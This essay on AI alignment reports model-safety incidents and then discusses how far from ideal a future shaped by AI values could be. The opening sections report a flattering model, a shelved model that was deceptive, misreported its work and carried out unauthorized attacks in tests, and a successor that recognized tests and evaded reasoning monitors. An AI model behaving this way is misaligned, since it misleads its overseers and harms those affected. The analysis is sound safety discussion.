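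The episode also shows that continued learning can make values worse. OpenAI had updated the model using new evidence of what people wanted, as the hopeful commenter imagined, but the evidence was misleading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones. OpenAI had already published guidelines instructing its models not to flatter. Afterwards, the company added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to hold back models with behavioral problems, even if they did well in user trials.

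### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI caught a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch. The model fell short in internal tests of whether it followed human intentions. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

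OpenAI gave up some improvements by shelving the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that these included less "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it remains difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. So a developer that corrects laziness may teach a model to overstep.

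Inaccurate reports are a particularly serious fault because people use reports to find other faults. OpenAI presumably detected this fault by comparing the model's reports with what it had done. That comparison is feasible in a test but much harder for a manager who has delegated a month of work and sees only the summary.

Different testers can also reach very different conclusions. In its own test, OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same model simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs by tampering with software that others rely on, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside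 the permitted scope but did it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. Even so, a company that relied only on its own test would have thought the problem was solved.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Between those events, it briefly paused training its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This restriction limits a model's actions during training without changing its inclinations.

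The evidence on whether OpenAI corrected the underlying fault is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

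OpenAI also found that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His conclusion is an inference, since a model that recognizes a test might behave just as well outside it. To find out whether it does, developers would need tests that the model cannot recognize or reliable records of what it does in ordinary use.

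## How far from ideal a future can be and still be tolerable

People may never correct some of an AI's mistakes, so it matters how good a future could be if those mistakes remain. The two sides often mix up three standards for judging such a future: whether it is close to the best one possible, whether it is good to live in, and whether it is better than extinction.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, defines a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. It uses gambles to define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain would be just as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The essay calls a future "near-best" if it is worth more than 0.9 and "mostly great"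 if worth more than 0.5.

On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1, a future that is good to live in has no fixed score. A society of wonderfully happy people around a single star might score 0.8 under one moral view and 0.0001 under another, though their lives would be the same in both cases.

Grace's "wondrous utopia" would be good to live in and better than extinction, but she allows that people could have designed a better one. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, replied to her 2019 post that he was less worried about imperfect AI being worse than today's imperfect institutions. He was more concerned that the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, after which it would be stuck with any remaining errors. He suggested the slogan "AI risk as the risk of missed opportunity". The two positions are compatible,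 because people could be glad to live in a future that is still much worse than it could have been.

A future can also meet other combinations of these standards. If people live splendidly on the labor of trillions of suffering digital minds, their future is good for them to live in but may be worse than extinction overall. If total happiness is what matters, the best future might contain a vast number of beings who are each less happy than people in a smaller society would be, and few people today might choose to live in it. A tolerable future has to be good to live in and clearly better than extinction, but it can be very far from the best.

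### How narrow the best target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures are a very small target. They test this on what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free at any given time. These people live in peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and animals hardly suffer.

Such a society could still lose most of the achievable value through mistakes its members never notice. If additional happy lives make the world better, a society that stays in one solar system gives up almost all the value it could have had. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose control to them. It might fill other planets with blissful minds that have no autonomy or growth, or refuse to do so when bliss was all that mattered. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on many of these questions no answer is safe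 according to most reasonable moral views. They add that the present world is already a moral catastrophe according to many views, for reasons such as factory farming, preventable child deaths, or widespread loss of faith. They do not claim that the present is worse than extinction according to these views.

They also offer a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor averages 0.5, but with five factors the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and fewer than 2 percent of futures are worth even half that.

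The model assumes that nobody is steering the factors, but an AI with approximately correct values would steer them. If it got each of five factors to 0.95, the future would be worth 0.77. The product would stay above a half with up to 13 factors at that level. In the earlier example of novelty and comfort, a ten percent error in one weight reduced the value by half a percent, and a hundred such reductions multiplied together would still leave about 60 percent. But a single factor at zero makes the product zero. Under this model, omissions are therefore disastrous, but there is a good deal of room for the small errors Grace expects.

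Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument concerns how value grows with resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also expect the best uses of matter and energy to be far better than ordinary good ones, so even a universe full of happy people could fall well short of the ideal.

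Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the target stays narrow even under most views on which value levels off and a few good galaxies are nearly as good as billions. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity's share is so small that adding to it still has roughly constant returns. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how one combines good and bad things.

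For example, suppose *x* star systems of good things are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that one system is worth half the upper limit of 1, and bad things subtract value by the same formula. A civilization that uses 10²² systems well and one badly then gets almost 1 for the good systems and loses 0.5 for the bad one. If we instead subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula, the same civilization scores almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this second method makes great futures easy to reach, but find it implausible because it implies that a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would together be worth no more than extinction, and that adding one happy star system would make the whole future mostly great.

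### Objections to the narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is unintuitive. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the assumption.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a person who is unsure which moral view is right and divides their belief equally among three views, which value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ways of comparing views make that gap larger on views where value has no limit,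 which pushes the result back toward the conclusion that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great.

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *No Easy Eutopia* is about how often futures would be mostly great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. An AI with approximately correct values would make such an effort, though its aim would be slightly off. The essay is therefore a reason to worry about small errors of aim only if one wants a future close to the best.

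In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse himself warned against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

*No Easy Eutopia* compares the best future to an island that a ship has to find. A reader in the same discussion asked why anyone should steer for an island they will probably miss instead of improving the ship so that it keeps reaching better waters. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb that doesn't require betting everything on a slim chance. He hoped that both approaches would mostly recommend the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader answered that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

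A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, doubted that any of this affects what people should do now. The commenter argued that if developers solve alignment and reasonably well-intentioned people are in charge of the first very powerful AI, those people can take their time working out what the best future is. The reply was that the questions do matter, but it is still unclear how much progress anyone can make on them. The commenter's plan also requires the AI to wait for the answer, so it depends on the AI accepting correction.

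### Does fragility prove too much?

If small differences in values ruin everything under strong optimization, other people's values should ruin everything too. Carlsmith reports a similar criticism that the economist Robin Hanson makes of people who fear AI. Hanson says they treat AIs as outsiders and want too much control over the values that shape the future. When they object that AIs' values will be too different from ours, he replies that future humans' values will be too. Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible, but thinks the fragility argument makes the discomfort behind it worse.

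Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. Both have human bodies and brains, and often the same habits of thought, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith asks what would stop the classical utilitarians from splitting further over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Ordinary selfishness is also a problem, because each person wants good things for themselves.

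Carlsmith then takes the reasoning to its extreme. People change a little whenever they read a book or fall in love, so someone who took the fragility of value seriously enough could trust only their present self with the future. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky does not believe this, but argues that anyone who accepts the general argument needs a further premise to avoid the same conclusion.

One response is to accept that other people are dangerous too. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* imagines a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient pleasure-producing systems, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss, so an AI that faithfully served one could cause a catastrophe by the other's standards.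 The page also notes that people might largely agree after extensive reflection.

Another response is that the differences among people are milder than those between people and AIs. People share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing. If these similarities kept their values close in every state of the world, the 2ε bound would limit the damage. Carlsmith grants the similarities but says nobody has shown that they are enough. The utilitarian and the Christian clearly disagree widely about the value of a universe of pleasure machines. The response is more convincing for errors that people do not share, such as valuing faked camera images.

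The three standards also weaken the objection somewhat. Carlsmith expects that many people with unlimited power would spare everyone else and make the future pleasant to live in. I might rate your ideal future at a billionth of the value of mine and still be delighted to live there. Small differences between people's values could then eliminate almost all the achievable value without making the world intolerable. If that is right, the general argument about small differences does not show that an AI's small errors would be intolerable, and anyone who claims they would be needs evidence about those errors in particular.

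### Values that need few resources

A small amount of resources is enough to satisfy some values almost completely. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist has no conflict with a neighbor who wants as many as possible. The benefit of many things people want for themselves and their families may also level off. A thousand times more housing would not make most families a thousand times better off.

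This matters most if an AI cares at least slightly about whether people get what they want. Suppose an AI has 10²² star systems and mainly wants to use them for some project of its own, whose value grows in proportion to the number of systems. It also gives people's welfare a weight of one millionth. If people have *x* systems, their welfare is *x*/(*x* + 1), so the AI maximizes

1 − *x*/10²² + 10⁻⁶ × *x*/(*x* + 1).

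The best choice for the AI is to give people about a hundred million star systems. This reduces its own project by only one part in a hundred trillion, and people get all but a hundred-millionth of the welfare they could have had. If human values instead grow in proportion to resources, the same gift is worth only one hundred-trillionth of the best possible future. The outcome would be pleasant to live in either way, but how close it comes to the best possible future depends on whether human values level off as resources grow.

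The calculation assumes that the AI cares about what people actually want. If it cared in a distorted way, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of badly granted wishes, it might use the hundred million systems for something people would hate.

Values that level off might also explain why people are less dangerous to each other than the fragility argument implies. Carlsmith asks whether, if so, developers could make an AI's values level off too. He considers it unproven that people's selfish wishes would level off enough for more impartial values to take over.

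### Sharing power

The frightening scenarios usually involve a single agent that takes over and optimizes everything. Societies have so far kept any one person from gaining that much power, partly through laws and checks on authority. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem is therefore partly about the balance of power. But many AIs with bad values are not obviously better than one, because AIs that want paperclips, staples and thumbtacks could divide the universe among themselves and still leave no people alive.

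Carlsmith has looked for a reason why shared power would protect you even if no powerful agent had exactly your values, and he has not found a strong one. With more agents, it is more likely that one shares your values, but an exact match would still be improbable. Rivals might stop each other from pushing their goals to extremes, but he could not think of a convincing example. Agents that have to deal with one another might also create something healthier than any would alone, though it is unclear why the result would be better by your standards.

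One commenter proposed that respect for autonomy could be the missing reason. An agent with this value might want others to run their own part of the future as they choose, and might even help them defend it. Such agents could optimize as hard as they liked within their own parts and still cooperate to protect the boundaries. Small differences in their other values would then do others little harm. The commenter was unsure whether respect for autonomy would itself survive long reflection. Living among other powerful agents might remind an AI of the principle, but would not by itself make the AI care about it.

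Another commenter argued that the rest of humanity could easily take any one person's property and kill them, but laws, morals and respect for others usually prevent it. The person keeps some freedom and a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and mostly does well. A reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that each birth adds somebody with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but doubted that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader also doubted that adding human-level AIs would necessarily be worse, unless they were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture, or inclined to form a coalition against people.

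These comparisons work best while people have something to offer. A new neighbor may become a doctor or a customer, and neighbors are roughly equal in strength. Yudkowsky expects AIs to become too powerful for people to trade with or defend themselves against, in which case the AIs might make peace among themselves and leave people out. Carlsmith agrees that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, though they need not rule everything.

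Carlsmith asked how a person could do well with no power at all. In appealing to respect for autonomy, the commenters also address a slightly different case, in which others let the person keep a little power. That could be nearly all a person needs if they value additional resources less and less as they get more, but it would achieve only a tiny part of what someone who wants as many flourishing galaxies as possible hoped for.

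### Worthless or worse than nothing

An AI that doesn't care about people would probably leave none alive. If it also has no use for conscious minds, the future would contain no happiness or suffering and be worth about 0, the same as extinction. An AI with nearly correct values has a reason to keep people alive, so it could produce a much better future or a much worse one.

Suppose an AI keeps ten billion people alive forever and gives them everything they need except company, which its score leaves out. Everything in each life apart from company is worth 10, and a life worth 0 is neither better nor worse than not existing. Whether these lives are worth living then depends on the floor, which is how bad life can get for lack of company.

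| Value of total isolation | Value of each life | Compared with an empty world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Much better |
| −5 | 5 | Better |
| −10 | 0 | Equal |
| −40 | −30 | Much worse |

In the last row, the AI's success at keeping people alive makes the outcome worse, because each additional person has a life not worth living. The earlier model cannot represent this because it multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so the worst outcome it allows is a future with zero value.

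How bad a future can get depends partly on whether people can survive without what the AI neglects. If it neglects food, the population dies and the suffering ends. But people can live for decades without company or freedom, especially if a capable AI looks after their health, so their suffering could last much longer. It also matters whether the AI changes people to suit its plans. Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that chooses endless repetition. He considers the result almost worthless, but the mind doesn't suffer from it. If an AI ignored boredom and put ordinary people through one superb experience forever, they could still get bored, and the experience could become torture.

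Bringing an AI's values closer to human ones may therefore not improve the future steadily. Moving from indifference to partial concern could make things worse if the AI then keeps people alive without caring about their suffering. An AI that learns from the human record seems unlikely to do this with pain and loneliness, since people complain about both constantly. It could more plausibly neglect the suffering of digital minds, which have left no such record. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a future society might treat digital minds as ordinary software even though they could vastly outnumber people.

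The weight these outcomes deserve depends on how bad the worst ones can be. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and the worst feasible future at either −1 or −10,000, depending on the moral view. An AI with a 99.9 percent chance of producing the first and a 0.1 percent chance of producing the second would be a gamble worth about 0.8 if the worst future is valued at −1, but about −9.2 if it is valued at −10,000, which would make extinction preferable. They regard this tendency to favor extinction as a strange consequence of views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would accept it more readily, since they have relatively little to fear from a universe of paperclips or bare rock.

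An AI that let people refuse its arrangements would limit how bad their lives could get. If the isolated people could leave and find each other, their lives would not stay much worse than what they could manage for themselves. The AI would have to respect that choice even when their reason for it counted for nothing in its score, and any digital minds it created would need the same right.
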